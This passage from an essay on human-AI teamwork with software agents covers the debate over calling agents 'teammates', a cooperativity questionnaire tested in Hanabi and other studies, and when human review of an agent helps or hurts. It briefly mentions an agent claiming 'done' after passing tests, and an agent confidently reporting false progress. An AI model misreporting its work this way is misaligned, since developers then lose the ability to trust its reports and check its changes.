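The cases illustrate drift well but are weak evidence of how much harm it does. Two involve small teams, the third is the researchers' own, and nobody has yet tested the framework on new work. The machine learning team might have drifted just as far without agents. Simply writing more down is not the remedy either. Lindley and colleagues cite work by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that files of background information made agents more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful.

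### The dispute over "teammate"

Many researchers call such agents teammates. Critics cited by Choudhuri and colleagues object that the language of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems and give machines credit that belongs to people. It can also make it unclear who is responsible. If the shop loses a day's orders, "the team made a mistake" leaves open whether the developer approved a change without checking it. Respondents to the Microsoft survey explained how they had rated AI on qualities such as owning the outcome, and in 59 per cent of these explanations they said that accountability had to stay with people.

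Calling an agent a "colleague" also invites misplaced trust. A human colleague who writes "done" takes on a duty to the reader and can be embarrassed if the claim is false, but the agent with 225 passed tests had no such duty when it wrote the same word.

A defender of coactive design can reply that the three criteria apply whatever the machine is called. The developer needs to know which programs the agent has found, regardless of whether she thinks of it as a teammate, an assistant or a tool.

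In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed separate questionnaires for how cooperative a partner seems and for the feeling of being a team. They took the cooperativity items from a list of traits by Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson that includes observability, directability and reliability. They tested the questionnaires in three studies with a total of 409 people.

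In one study, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from their partner. Each student played with another person, with a program that followed rules taken from human play, and with a program that had learned by trial and error. The average cooperativity scores, out of six, were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the learning program. Before they filled in the questionnaire, the students learned whether their partner had been human, so the small gap between the person and the rule-based program may partly reflect attitudes to machines, but such attitudes can hardly explain the much larger gap between the two programs.

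In another study, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot. In the last study, 133 drivers answered questions about Tesla's trip planner, which suggests routes and charging stops. Attig and colleagues did not use the team scale in that study, because the planner has too little agency for anyone to feel part of a team with it. Answers on the cooperativity scale were still consistent, which supports the defender's reply. People can judge whether a system is open to inspection and direction without regarding it as a teammate.

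The scale is less useful for finding out what to fix. Answers to its 14 items tend to rise and fall together, so a designer can't tell from a low score whether the problem is observability or directability. The items also begin "I had the feeling that", so an agent that confidently reports false progress could score well. Attig and colleagues have not yet linked the scores to performance. On the team scale, people's ratings of their own contribution also barely varied across the three Hanabi partners (4.5, 4.7 and 4.6), although they rated the partners very differently.

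The defender's reply settles what to build, but it doesn't justify calling the agent a "teammate". The criteria don't determine who is responsible for a mistake. An interdependence table makes some of the hidden labour visible, because it has a separate column for the developer's answers, checks and approval. The critics have the stronger argument about language, since a designer loses nothing by writing "agent" where the literature uses "teammate".

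### When one would do better than two

Calling a person and a machine a team also doesn't mean they work well together. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Gains were more likely if people could tell when to rely on the AI.

Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose an agent makes 90 of 100 decisions correctly and a person working alone makes 80. The person reviews the agent's decisions, corrects six of its ten mistakes and wrongly reverses eight of its correct decisions. The pair ends up with

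90 + 6 − 8 = 88.

In this case, the person and agent together do better than the person alone but worse than the agent alone. Having the person review the agent's decisions improves the result only if they correct more decisions than they spoil. More information from the agent won't necessarily help. Choudhuri and colleagues cite evidence that transparency can make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. Asking people to think for themselves first reduces this overreliance but makes them like the tool less.

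The finding challenges the value of soft interdependence, but it applies less where the interdependence is hard. The agent cannot know what the accountants need unless somebody tells it, so that step has no "better partner alone" to compare with. In the database job, the developer should therefore spend most of her time on the scope, the list of programs and the switch. If she reviews the rewritten code line by line because she feels she ought to contribute, she may make it worse.
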